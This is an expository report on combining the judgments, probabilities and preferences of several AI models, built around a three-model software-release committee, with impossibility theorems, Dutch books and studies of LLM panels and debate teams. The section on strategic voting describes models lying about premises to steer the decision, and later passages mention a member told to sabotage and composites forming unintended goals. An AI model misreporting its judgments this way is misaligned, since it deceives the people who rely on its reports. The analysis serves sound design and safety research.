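# Combining the beliefs and preferences of several agents, and when a composite AI system acts as one agent

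## What is combined, and what would make the result one agent

Aggregation turns the opinions or wishes of several agents into one position on which the group can act. Judges do it when they vote on a verdict, and forecasters do it when they average their estimates. Social choice theory, the field that studies such procedures, began with the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet, who published an analysis of majority decisions in 1785. It took its modern form after the economist Kenneth Arrow's work in the early 1950s. Most of the theory concerned people, such as voters, jurors and committee members, but it applies just as well to an AI system that engineers assemble from several models, or from several calls to the same model, and that must give its user one answer.

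From here on, a component is one agent, model or model call inside a larger system, and a composite is a system of interacting components, considered as a whole.

The running example in this report is a committee of three AI models that decides whether a company should release a new version of its software. The models read the code and the test results. They may disagree about whether the software contains a serious flaw, how likely a flaw is, or how much a delay would matter, but the company needs one decision from them. Later sections add numbers to this example.

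An aggregation rule is a function that takes the components' judgments, probabilities or preferences and returns one for the composite. Examples include majority rule and dictatorship, in which the output always copies one fixed component. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that the rule is the mapping from inputs to outputs, whatever instructions carry it out. A script that counts votes and a fourth model that reads the three reports implement the same rule if they reach the same decision in every case. Three models that vote yes or no can produce eight combinations of votes, and a rule must assign a yes or a no to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Most of these are absurd, so theorists state conditions that a sensible rule should meet and work out which rules meet them.

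### Judgments, probabilities and preferences

The models on the committee could report judgments, probabilities or preferences. A judgment accepts or rejects a proposition outright, as in "the software contains no serious flaw." A probability is a number for how likely a proposition is to be true, as in "the chance of a serious flaw is 20%." A preference ranks options, as in "a trial with a few users is better than a release to everyone."

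The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, whom Grossi and Pigozzi quote in *Judgment Aggregation*, distinguished judgments from preferences. Two people can have different preferences without either being wrong, but if their judgments differ, each must think that at least one of them is mistaken. So more evidence can settle a dispute between models over whether a flaw exists, but not one over how much a week's delay matters. A yes-or-no vote on release mixes the two, since a model may vote no because it suspects a flaw or because it cares little about delay.

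Coherence means something different for each kind of input. Judgments are coherent if they are logically consistent, meaning they could all be true together. For example, a committee is incoherent if it accepts that a piece of software passed the security review and that any software that passed is fit for release, but rejects that this software is fit for release. Grossi and Pigozzi also require a set of judgments to be complete, meaning that it contains either each proposition on the agenda or that proposition's negation. Without this requirement, a group could avoid contradicting itself by withholding judgment.

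Probabilities are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability. Each lies between 0 and 1, a proposition certain to be true gets 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible propositions is true equals the sum of their probabilities.

Preferences are coherent if one utility function represents them. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for better. When outcomes are uncertain, the chooser ranks options by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities:

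EU(option) = Σ P(outcome) × u(outcome)

Suppose that releasing sound software has utility 10, releasing flawed software −30, and holding back 0. At a 20% chance of a flaw, releasing has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2, so it is better than holding back. At a 30% chance, its expected utility is −2, so holding back is better.

Preferences that satisfy four axioms take this form, at least when the number of possible outcomes is finite. Completeness requires the chooser to rank any two options or count them as equally good. Transitivity requires that a chooser who prefers x to y and y to z also prefer x to z. Independence requires, roughly, that mixing each of two options with the same third option, at the same odds, leave their order unchanged. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no change in the odds could make up for them.

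A further condition, known as unanimity or the Pareto condition, requires the composite to prefer one option to another whenever all its components do. If all three models would rather run a trial than release to everyone, the committee must prefer the trial too. This condition is hard to object to, but it is one of several that impossibility theorems such as Arrow's show cannot all be satisfied together.

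### Dutch books and money pumps

The traditional reason to care whether a committee is coherent is that an incoherent agent will accept a set of deals that is bound to leave it worse off.

For probabilities, such a set is called a Dutch book. Each bet is acceptable at the stated probabilities, but together the bets lose money whatever happens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives a minimal example that is easy to apply to the committee. Suppose the committee assigns probability 0.6 to "there is a serious flaw" and 0.5 to "there is none". It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if there is a flaw, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if there is not. The two tickets cost $1.10 together and exactly one pays out, so the committee loses 10 cents either way.

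The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the general result that an agent whose probabilities break the axioms can always be offered a set of bets that it considers fair but that together guarantee it a loss. The converse is that no such set exists if its probabilities obey the axioms, though this needs some restrictions, for example to a finite number of bets. An agent with inconsistent probabilities won't necessarily lose money, because it may refuse to bet or never meet anyone who notices the inconsistency. The same prices would even guarantee it a profit if buyer and seller were exchanged. A loss is much more likely for a system that has to quote prices to opponents who are trying to win.

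For preferences the counterpart is a money pump: a sequence of trades, each acceptable when offered, that leaves the trader worse off than at the start. Suppose the three models rank the committee's options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | full release | trial | hold back |
| Model 2 | trial | hold back | full release |
| Model 3 | hold back | full release | trial |

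By two votes to one, the committee prefers a full release to a trial, a trial to holding back, and holding back to a full release. Suppose it plans a full release and will pay $1 for any change that a majority favours. It pays to switch to holding back, then to a trial, then back to the full release, and ends up with its original plan and $3 less. The circular preferences come from the voting, since no single model has them. Condorcet knew of this problem.

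In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes one person, a new professor, who pays a dean $20 for each of three swaps between job contracts and ends up with the first contract again. Gustafsson grants that a professor who knew all the offers in advance would stop after the first swap, and so gives a second version in which the payment comes at the beginning. There the professor foresees that refusing to pay would lead, through later choices that each look right at the time, to a contract worse than keeping the first one and paying the fee. The professor therefore pays to keep a contract that was available for free. Gustafsson finds compelling arguments of this type for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity.

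### Kinds of composite

The simplest way to build the committee is to run three copies of one model on the same question and take the majority answer. Engineers call this self-consistency when they sample several answers from a single model and keep the most common one.

Another design gives each model part of the question. One checks security, one checks performance, one estimates how users will react, and the system combines their answers. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, shows that the combined answers can be incoherent even when each specialist's own answers are coherent. For example, if one component puts the probability of a Republican win at 0.6 and another puts that of a Democratic win at 0.6, the combined forecast adds up to 1.2. When every component answers every question coherently, averaging their probabilities keeps the result coherent. Specialists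 can't be averaged this way because only one of them answers each question, which is done to save model calls.

A single model can also be open to a Dutch book if its answers come from separate conversations. Filbry and colleagues asked three language models for the probabilities of logically related future events, either in separate chats or in one. In separate chats, almost every pairing of model and probability rule allowed a Dutch book in more than half the scenarios. Within one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. These are not the strongest models of late 2026, and the percentages are rough because each rule had only ten scenarios. The drop is still large, and it supports counting each model call as a separate component.

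In a team, the components are language-model agents that exchange messages, often under a coordinator that divides up the work and writes the final answer. The code may not specify an aggregation rule. If the coordinator reads three reports and writes a decision, the only way to find out what rule it follows is to vary the reports and see how the decisions change.

The last kind has no separate parts. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) analyses one network as if it were a collection of interacting subagents, much as one might describe a person as a set of desires to eat, sleep and play. Each subagent is a probability distribution over outcomes, and it counts as favouring the outcomes to which it gives high probability. The subagents are a way of describing the network, not parts that someone built into it, and the description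 has to be judged by what it explains.

### Accuracy, coherence and agency

Anyone assessing the committee might ask whether it is right about the software, whether its answers are consistent with each other, or whether it behaves as a single agent. People easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Coherent estimates can still be inaccurate. If a committee puts the chance of a flaw in some code at 1% and the chance of no flaw at 99%, its estimates are coherent, but they are badly wrong if the code is full of flaws. Estimates of 5% and 96% are incoherent because they add up to 101%, yet they may be nearly right. Majority voting can likewise improve accuracy and still produce incoherent results. Condorcet proved that if jurors judge independently and each is right more often than not, a majority of them is more reliable than any one juror, and its reliability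 approaches certainty as the jury grows. But majority voting also produces the circular preferences in the table above.

Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, make a similar point about a narrower property they also call coherence, which is whether a model's present predictions agree with its expected predictions after learning more. A model can predict accurately at every input and still fail this test. In their experiments, the failure often changed which data a model selected next, but how much harm that did depended mainly on the model's accuracy. They treat incoherence as a warning, which seems right. Repairing it can help somewhat. Kotawala proves that replacing incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones brings them closer to the true probabilities, provided the logical relations assumed between the questions really hold,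 though they may still be far from the true values.

Whether a composite is itself an agent is a separate question. From here on, a "collective agent" is a composite whose behaviour is well predicted by treating it as one agent pursuing one goal. This definition follows *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026). It is less demanding than much of the philosophical literature, which looks for shared intentions or for members who model one another's minds. Lawyers have long accepted something similar. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) treats the corporation as the standard case of a collective that is itself an agent, though whether collectives can also bear moral responsibility remains in dispute.

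Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate the idea with the actor-critic method, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic estimates how much reward an action will bring, and the actor picks the action that the critic rates highest. The critic minimises prediction error and the actor maximises the critic's score, so neither maximises the reward itself, but together they behave like an agent that wants the reward. A definition this permissive needs to exclude trivial goals. Anything, even a stone, "maximises" a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, so the goal has to yield predictions that could turn out false.

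Whether a composite system's beliefs and preferences are coherent does not determine whether it acts as one agent. A service that averages three weather forecasts can publish perfectly coherent probabilities without pursuing any goal. Conversely, a release committee might have cyclic preferences over a few rare sets of options, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and still work so consistently towards shipping on time that it would make sense for an outsider to treat it as an agent with that goal.

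### The order of work

The decisions that face someone who builds or assesses a composite come in a natural order, because each one limits the next.

1. Decide what to combine. Votes are cheap to collect, but they throw away every degree of doubt. Probabilities keep the doubt, and the company then needs utilities before it can act on them.
2. Choose an aggregation rule. The impossibility theorems rule out one with every attractive property, so the choice turns on which property this particular system can do without.
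3. Test whether the composite can be exploited. The test has to put related questions and offers to the whole system, since components that each pass on their own can still add up to 1.2.
4. Test whether it acts as one agent. The assessor changes the circumstances and checks whether a single goal predicts how the composite responds.
5. Judge the consequences for safety. An incoherent committee is open to exploitation, while a coherent one may pursue a bad goal as efficiently as a good one. Jørgensen and colleagues worry in particular that simple AI systems could form, without anyone intending it, a collective agent with goals that none of them has. Checking the models one at a time would miss this. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) draws the practical conclusion that good behaviour by the components does not guarantee good behaviour by the system, and that assessors have to look for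 the effects at the level of the whole.

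## Combining yes-or-no judgments

Suppose the company's policy is to release a version of its software if and only if that version is secure and well tested. Each of the three models on the committee answers three yes-or-no questions, and the committee decides each one by majority vote.

| | Secure? | Well tested? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | no | no |
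| Model 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each model applies the policy correctly, but the committee does not. On each question the vote is two to one, and the committee concludes that the software is secure, that it is well tested, and that the company should not release it. Only Model 1 judges the software both secure and well tested, so only Model 1 supports releasing it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The questions about security and testing are the premises, and the question about release is the conclusion.

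A system that reports only its vote on release will look consistent. The contradiction appears when someone asks why the committee held the software back, because a majority rejects each possible reason.

### From the courtroom to a theorem

The problem first came up in law, where Kornhauser and Sager described it in 1986 in courts with several judges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces the formal theory to their "doctrinal paradox". The usual illustration is a contract case, in which the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges can vote on those two issues and derive the verdict, or they can vote on the verdict directly, and the two methods can give opposite verdicts. A judge sitting alone would reach the same verdict either way. Legal scholars never settled which method courts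 should use. The philosopher Philip Pettit later pointed out that any group that bases its decisions on reasons has the same problem, and he gave it its present name.

List's *Collective Wisdom* retells a case that the social theorist Jon Elster found in the French Constituent Assembly of 1789, which had to decide whether to add a second chamber to the legislature. The Assembly had three factions of roughly equal size. The moderates wanted a stable regime and expected a second chamber to provide it. The radicals wanted stability but thought a second chamber would undermine it. The reactionaries did not want stability and thought a second chamber would bring it. So most members wanted stability, most believed a second chamber would produce it, and most opposed adding one. The Assembly voted only on whether to add the chamber, and rejected the proposal.

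The obvious response is to look for a better rule than majority voting. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that no rule can meet all of the following conditions when the propositions are connected in the way that the committee's are:

- Any consistent input. The rule gives a result for every combination of judgments that the models might submit, as long as each model's own judgments are complete and consistent.
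- Complete and consistent output. The committee's own judgments are complete and consistent as well.
- Equal voters. If two models exchange their judgments, the result stays the same.
- The same treatment of every proposition. The committee's judgment on a proposition depends only on the models' judgments on that proposition, and a pattern of votes that carries one proposition carries any other.

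The votes in the table show why. Exactly two models accept each of the statements "the software is secure", "it is well tested" and "do not release it". The rule counts voters equally, so it doesn't matter which two, and it treats all propositions alike, so the committee must accept all three statements or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts the policy. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that the software is neither secure nor well tested and that the company should release it, which also contradicts the policy.

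The argument extends to a committee of any size. We can build a larger odd-sized committee by adding models in pairs, one that accepts both premises and one that rejects both. Each pair adds one vote to each of the three statements, so their support stays equal. In an even-sized committee, an even split on a single question gives "secure" and "not secure" the same support, so the committee must accept both or neither.

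The committee's three questions have four consistent sets of answers, so three models can submit 4³ = 64 combinations. If a rule must return one of the four sets for each combination, there are 4⁶⁴ possible rules, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The theorem shows that every one of them either gives some model more influence than another or treats some proposition differently from the rest.

Later theorems drop the requirement that voters be treated equally, but this makes few more rules possible. Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees showed that the remaining conditions leave only dictatorship, as List reports in *Group knowledge and group rationality*. A version by Franz Dietrich and List also allows, for some sets of propositions, an inverse dictatorship, which always adopts the opposite of one voter's judgments. This fails for the release committee because reversing Model 2's judgments gives the inconsistent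 result that the software is insecure, well tested and ready for release. Letting the committee leave questions open doesn't help much either. In *Judgment aggregation with consistency alone*, Dietrich and List (2007) required only that judgments be consistent, and still found that any rule that is neutral between accepting and rejecting each proposition is dictatorial.

A rule that meets the conditions cannot exclude contradictions, though they may be uncommon. A builder who wants to exclude them has to decide which condition to give up.

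### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

Most proposals give up treating every proposition the same way. Under premise-based voting, the committee takes majority votes on "secure" and "well tested" and derives its answer about release from the results. With the votes above, it releases the software. Under conclusion-based voting, it votes only on release and holds the software back.

Premise-based voting always yields a complete and consistent set of judgments here, and the committee can give reasons for its decision. But the committee may act against the majority's view of what to do, as it does in this example, and it can even act against everyone's view. If the policy adds a third condition, that the software be well documented, and each model thinks the software fails a different condition, then each condition passes by two votes to one. The committee therefore releases software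 that all three models wanted to hold back, which violates the unanimity condition.

Conclusion-based voting can't do that, but it leaves the committee with no position on the premises. The method is acceptable if the company needs only a decision, but it is a poor choice if developers need to know what to fix or if the company will reuse the judgment about security.

Premise-based voting also requires someone to decide which propositions are the premises. The choice is easy for the release policy, which defines release in terms of the other two propositions, but often nothing determines it. List gives the example of an air-pollution panel whose three propositions are that pollution exceeds a certain level, that pollution above that level causes disease, and that residents face a higher risk of disease. Any two can serve as premises for the third, and each choice gives the panel a different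 set of judgments from the same votes.

### Voting in a fixed order

A committee can also take the questions one at a time and hold a vote only where its earlier answers leave the matter open. Grossi and Pigozzi call this the sequential priority approach. The result is always consistent, but it depends on the order:

| Order of questions | Secure? | Well tested? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| secure, well tested, release | yes | yes | yes (derived) |
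| release, secure, well tested | yes | no (derived) | no |
| release, well tested, secure | no (derived) | yes | no |

In the second row, the committee has decided against release and accepted that the software is secure, so it must conclude that the testing was poor, although two of the three models judged the testing to be good. Theorists call this dependence on the order of decisions path dependence. Whoever sets the order can choose among three outcomes without changing any votes.

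A team of language models can easily adopt a fixed order by accident. It does so if its coordinator raises the questions one after another in a single conversation and keeps each answer consistent with the earlier ones. The order of the questions in the coordinator's prompt may then determine whether the software is released.

### Supermajorities and restricted inputs

Another option is to accept a proposition only if a large share of the models accepts it. For the release committee, any threshold above two thirds prevents contradictions. If more than two thirds of the models accept each of three statements, fewer than one third reject each one, so at least one model accepts all three. Since every model is consistent, so are the three statements.

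The drawback is that the committee has no judgment on a question when too few models agree. With three models, a threshold above two thirds means unanimity, so the committee in the table has no judgment on any of its questions. A larger committee can accept some propositions but not what follows from them. Suppose a committee of nine models requires seven votes. Seven models accept "secure", seven accept "well tested", and five accept both. The committee then accepts both premises but has no position on release, which has five votes for it and four against. Its judgments are consistent, but they leave out an obvious conclusion.

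One could require the committee to accept whatever follows from the propositions it has accepted. List reports that, if the rule must also respect unanimous judgments, this leaves only oligarchies, in which a fixed group of voters must all agree before the committee accepts anything. The group can range from a single voter, which makes the rule a dictatorship, to all the voters, which makes it the unanimity rule. The company will need a default for undecided cases, such as holding the software back, and if the threshold is high, the default may apply to most decisions.

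Majority judgments are also consistent if the voters can be arranged in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all to the left or all to the right of those who reject it. List (2002) proved this in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*. With an odd number of voters, the majority agrees on every proposition with the middle voter, whose judgments are consistent, so the majority's are too. Models that differ only in how strict they are would line up this way. The models in the table don't, and a builder can rarely guarantee that theirs will.

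### Choosing the nearest consistent answer

Pigozzi (2006), in *Belief merging and the discursive dilemma*, considers both premise-based and conclusion-based voting unsatisfactory and borrows a method that computer scientists use to merge databases that contradict each other. The method first excludes inconsistent results, then selects the best of the rest. In the simplest version, the committee adopts the consistent set of answers that disagrees least often with the models' answers, counted across all models and questions.

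For the release committee, there are four candidates:

| Candidate (secure, well tested, release) | Disagreements with Models 1, 2 and 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 0 + 2 + 2 | 4 |
| yes, no, no | 2 + 0 + 2 | 4 |
| no, yes, no | 2 + 2 + 0 | 4 |
| no, no, no | 3 + 1 + 1 | 5 |

Three candidates tie, so a tie-breaker decides whether the committee releases the software. Ties are less of a problem with more voters. A more lasting problem is that the result depends on how many questions cover each point. If the script includes the release question twice, in different words, the totals become 6, 5, 5 and 6, and the committee holds the software back even though no model has changed its answers.

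One advantage of this version of the method is that it returns exactly the majority judgments whenever they are consistent. *Notes to Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* (Pigozzi 2021) calls this property majority preservation.

### Strategic voting

Premise-based voting may give some models an incentive to lie. Model 2 thinks the software is secure but badly tested, so it opposes release. If it votes honestly, the software is released. If it falsely reports that the software is insecure, "secure" loses by two votes to one and the software is not released. Model 3 can do the same by lying about the tests. List notes that the reactionaries and the radicals of 1789 would both have had this incentive if the Assembly had voted on the premises.

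Conclusion-based voting is safer against misreporting, because with a single vote on release, a model that cares only about the decision can do no better than to vote honestly. But no rule removes the problem altogether. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) count a rule as open to manipulation if a voter who disagrees with the group's answer to some question can ever move that answer towards their own view by misreporting. They prove that a rule that prevents this must decide each question from the votes on that question alone. When the questions are connected, such a rule cannot also meet all three of these conditions: giving consistent results, treating voters equally and being neutral between competing sets of answers.

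The theorem concerns opportunities to manipulate the result by misreporting, which a voter may not want to use. Whether an AI model would use them probably depends on its training. Rewarding a model based on the committee's final decision gives it an incentive to misreport a premise. Scoring each of its answers separately for accuracy avoids this, so a builder who wants premise-based voting should prefer that method.

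### Which procedure is right more often

Premise-based and conclusion-based voting also differ in accuracy. Suppose that each model is right about each premise with probability 0.7, and that all these judgments are independent. A majority of the three is right about a given premise if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If the software really is secure and well tested, premise-based voting reaches the correct conclusion when both majorities are right, so with probability 0.784² ≈ 0.61. Conclusion-based voting does worse. A single model favours release only if it is right about both premises, which has probability 0.7² = 0.49, and the probability that at least two of the three models favour release is

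0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 ≈ 0.118 + 0.367 ≈ 0.49

If the software is neither secure nor well tested, voting directly on release becomes more reliable than premise-based voting. Premise-based voting goes wrong only if the majorities on both premises are wrong, which has probability 0.216² ≈ 0.05. A single model wrongly favours release with probability 0.3² = 0.09, so a majority does so with probability 0.09³ + 3 × 0.09² × 0.91 ≈ 0.02. The same calculation can be done for software that meets just one of the two conditions.

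| The software is | One model alone | Premise-based vote | Conclusion-based vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| secure and well tested | 49% | 61% | 49% |
| only one of the two | 79% | 83% | 89% |
| neither | 91% | 95% | 98% |

If two models favour release, each of them accepts both premises, so premise-based voting releases the software whenever conclusion-based voting does. It also releases the software in every discursive dilemma. The difference between the two columns is therefore the probability of a dilemma, which is about 13% for good software, 6% for software that meets one condition and 2% for software that meets neither.

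Which procedure is better depends on how often the software is good and how much harm a bad release does. The earlier example assigned utilities of 10 to releasing good software, −30 to releasing bad software and 0 to holding back. With these utilities, and if bad software always fails just one condition, premise-based voting gains an average of 0.13 × 10 ≈ 1.3 per good version and loses an average of 0.056 × 30 ≈ 1.7 per bad version. It is better only if more than about 56% of the versions that reach the committee are good.

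List shows that, as the number of independent voters grows, premise-based voting becomes almost certain to be right about both the premises and the conclusion, by Condorcet's jury theorem. Conclusion-based voting becomes almost certain to reject good software unless each voter's accuracy on each premise exceeds √0.5, or about 0.71. If that accuracy is 0.7, a committee of 101 models voting directly on release would approve good software only about 42% of the time. These results assume that voters are independent, but models with similar training may not be.

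Siebe (2024), in *The interdependence of social deliberation and judgment aggregation*, argues that which voting procedure is more accurate also depends on how the voters deliberated beforehand, and that which form of deliberation is best depends on how they will vote. In both of Siebe's models, discussion makes the individual voters more reliable but the group less reliable. A builder who adds a round of debate should therefore test the debate and the vote together.

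### When the answers are numbers

Components often report quantities, such as the number of users a fault would affect. Dietrich and List extend the theory to quantities with an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's total is the product of their other two estimates. The median estimates are 106,000 euros per worker, 26 million workers and a total of 2,900 billion euros, but the first two medians multiply to 2,756 billion. The average total also differs from the product of the other two averages.

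For a yes-or-no question the median answer is the majority answer, if yes counts as 1 and no as 0, so this is the discursive dilemma in numerical form. Dietrich and List prove a matching impossibility theorem for any problem in which three or more questions constrain one another jointly. Their comparison of familiar rules comes to this:

| Rule | Always consistent | Equal voters | Each question decided separately | Safe from manipulation |
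|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Average | no | yes | yes | no |
| Most common complete set of answers | yes | yes | no | no |
| Nearest consistent answer | yes | yes | no | no |
| Dictatorship | yes | no | yes | yes |

They judge that the median does reasonably well overall. One absurd estimate can shift an average a long way but barely affects a median, and voters can't pull a median in the direction they want by exaggerating, as they can with an average. However, the medians of related quantities can be inconsistent with each other. They suggest taking medians only for the basic quantities and calculating the rest from those, which is the numerical version of premise-based voting.

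This keeps the basic quantities safe from manipulation, but the choice of premises affects the result here too. If output per worker and the number of workers are basic, total output is 2,756 billion euros. If total output and the number of workers are basic, total output is 2,900 billion euros and output per worker rises from 106,000 to about 111,500 euros. For the economy or the climate, where the quantities all affect one another, there may be no principled way to choose. The choice is easier for a software pipeline, because its designers usually know which figures they measure and which they calculate.

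### When new information arrives

A committee that works for months will receive new facts between votes. The company can give a new fact to the models, let each one revise its judgments, and then take a vote. Or it can revise the committee's existing judgments directly. Ideally, both methods would produce the same judgments.

If an outside audit establishes that the software in the first table is secure, Models 1 and 2 change nothing, because they already thought so. Model 3 had doubted that the software was secure but thought it was well tested, so it now favours release, and a new vote goes two to one for release. But the committee had already accepted by majority that the software was secure. If the company instead revises the committee's judgments directly, the audit changes nothing and the vote against release stands.

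A theorem proved in 2024 shows that this problem is hard to avoid. It places three modest conditions on revision: accept what you learn, change nothing if you already accepted it, and never turn complete and consistent judgments into incomplete or inconsistent ones. For connected propositions, the two routes can then disagree under any rule that allows every consistent input, treats all propositions alike, never drops a proposition because it gains support, and neither is an oligarchy nor ignores its inputs. The proof does not assume that the committee's judgments are consistent, and the disagreement can arise even when they are.

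Premise-based voting avoids this problem if revision works in the same way, with the committee first updating its judgments on the premises and then deriving the conclusion again. In the audit example, the committee favours release both before and after the revision. This is another argument for premise-based voting in long-running systems, but the method has a drawback. If a trusted customer reports that the software is unfit for release but doesn't say why, the committee may have no premise to change and may go on recommending release despite the report.

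With other rules, the result may depend on whether the models receive new evidence before they vote or a coordinator uses it to revise their decision afterwards. Builders should choose between these options in advance and test the choice as part of the aggregation rule.

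## Checking whether more votes add accuracy

The comparison of premise-based with conclusion-based voting assumed that the models make their mistakes independently. The usual argument for adding models to a committee, Condorcet's jury theorem, assumes the same. The theorem concerns a single yes-or-no question, so the discursive dilemma can't arise. If each of N voters (an odd number) is right with the same probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

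P = Σ C(N, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above N/2

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of N. If p is above one half, P rises towards 1 as the committee grows. For nine models that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right when five, six, seven, eight or nine of them are:

0.172 + 0.267 + 0.267 + 0.156 + 0.040 ≈ 0.90

A majority of three such models is right 78% of the time, so the other six add 12 percentage points. The theorem also implies that adding votes lowers accuracy when each model is right less than half the time. If each model is right 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right about 27% of the time.

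Even when errors are independent, a group's majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. If three models are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time, their majority is right about 87% of the time, so the company would do better to use the first model alone.

### How many votes a committee really has

To measure dependence, give each model a 1 for every question it gets wrong and a 0 for every question it gets right, and let r be the average correlation between two models' records. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same questions. The average of N such records has a variance (1 + (N − 1)r)/N times that of a single record. With n independent voters the factor would be 1/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

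n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

With nine models and r = 0.44, the effective number of votes is 9/4.52, or about two. Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, about 2.3 here.

Majorities with the same effective number of votes can differ in accuracy. Suppose each of nine models is right on 87.5% of ordinary questions, which make up three quarters of the total, and on 17.5% of the rest, which contain some trap. If the models err independently within each kind of question, each is right 70% of the time overall, and the correlation between any two is about 0.44. The majority gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and about 1% of the traps, for a total of 75%. If the same correlation arose because all nine models gave one shared answer on a random 44% of questions and voted independently on the others, the majority would be right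 81% of the time. A builder therefore has to measure the majority's accuracy as well as the correlation.

### Panels of language models

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven developers on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. In the first two, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third they chose between two hypotheses, and in the fourth between two answers to a user's request. For the first three datasets, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators.

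| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single model | Prediction for independent voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentences) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (sentences) | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (hypotheses) | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (answers) | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Kohli picked the best model after seeing the answers, which slightly overstates its accuracy but is unlikely to account for the 6.5 points in the second row. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest, and newer ones may have different correlations.

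Using models from several developers did not make their errors independent. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from two different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. On the first dataset, all nine models agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9% of them, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. A unanimous report that the software has no serious flaw is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be from models with independent errors.

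Copies of one model make even more similar errors than different models do. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 13 small open models in teams of up to 30 copies. Going from two copies to 30 raised the accuracy of the most common answer by only 0.3 to 1.3 points, depending on the benchmark. But on a set of school mathematics problems, the chance that at least one copy was right rose from 34% with one copy to 54% with 30. Voting can't use those correct answers, because with more copies the vote settles on whatever answer the model gives most often, right or wrong. Two models that reasoned before answering gained more, 7.2 and 2.8 points between one copy and 30. The other models had to answer before explaining themselves, so their results probably understate how much voting can help a model that reasons first.

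Fortuna and Bertalanič also searched for the best mixed team of five models. That team scored 83.2%, while its strongest member scored 86.8% alone. Mixing worked better for rough numerical estimates, where one model's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. A team of five models from different developers had a smaller average error than any of its members. Averaging over copies of one model removed only about 6% of the error.

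Part of the disagreement over panels comes from what they are compared with. As Kohli notes, an influential earlier study in favour of panels compared them with the average judge, and a panel can easily beat its average member while doing worse than its best one.

### Teams that discuss before they vote

Discussion might fix this if the weaker models learned to follow the stronger one. Researchers at Stanford, Emory and Apple tested this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026). They let teams of four models talk for four rounds and then took a majority vote. In one task, the team ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon, and only one member had seen NASA's reasoning about them. Even when the researchers named this expert in the prompt and urged the others to defer, the team's error was about 82% larger than the expert's.

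The transcripts suggest why. In one, the expert explained why a heating unit should stay low on the list, and another model responded by proposing eighth place as a compromise. Teams did worse the more often non-experts proposed a middle position, and better the more often they deferred to the expert. Larger teams also did worse. But the habit of compromising also meant that a member told to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

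These ranking tasks used small, older models. For question-answering benchmarks, Pappu and colleagues used stronger models and 100 questions per benchmark:

| Benchmark | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best single model | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
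| Humanity's Last Exam (text) | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79% |

The paper's headline figure, that teams fall 6.3% to 41.1% short, compares the first column with the last. This standard is hard to meet because it requires picking the right member for every question. Teams without a named expert scored a point or two below the best single model on four benchmarks, a difference that could be due to chance, and about 10 points below it on the fifth. Teams with a named expert beat the best single model on four of the five. However, the researchers used the correct answers to choose the expert for each question, and a company wouldn't have those answers. In practice, these teams gained nothing from discussion unless someone outside the team already knew which member to trust.

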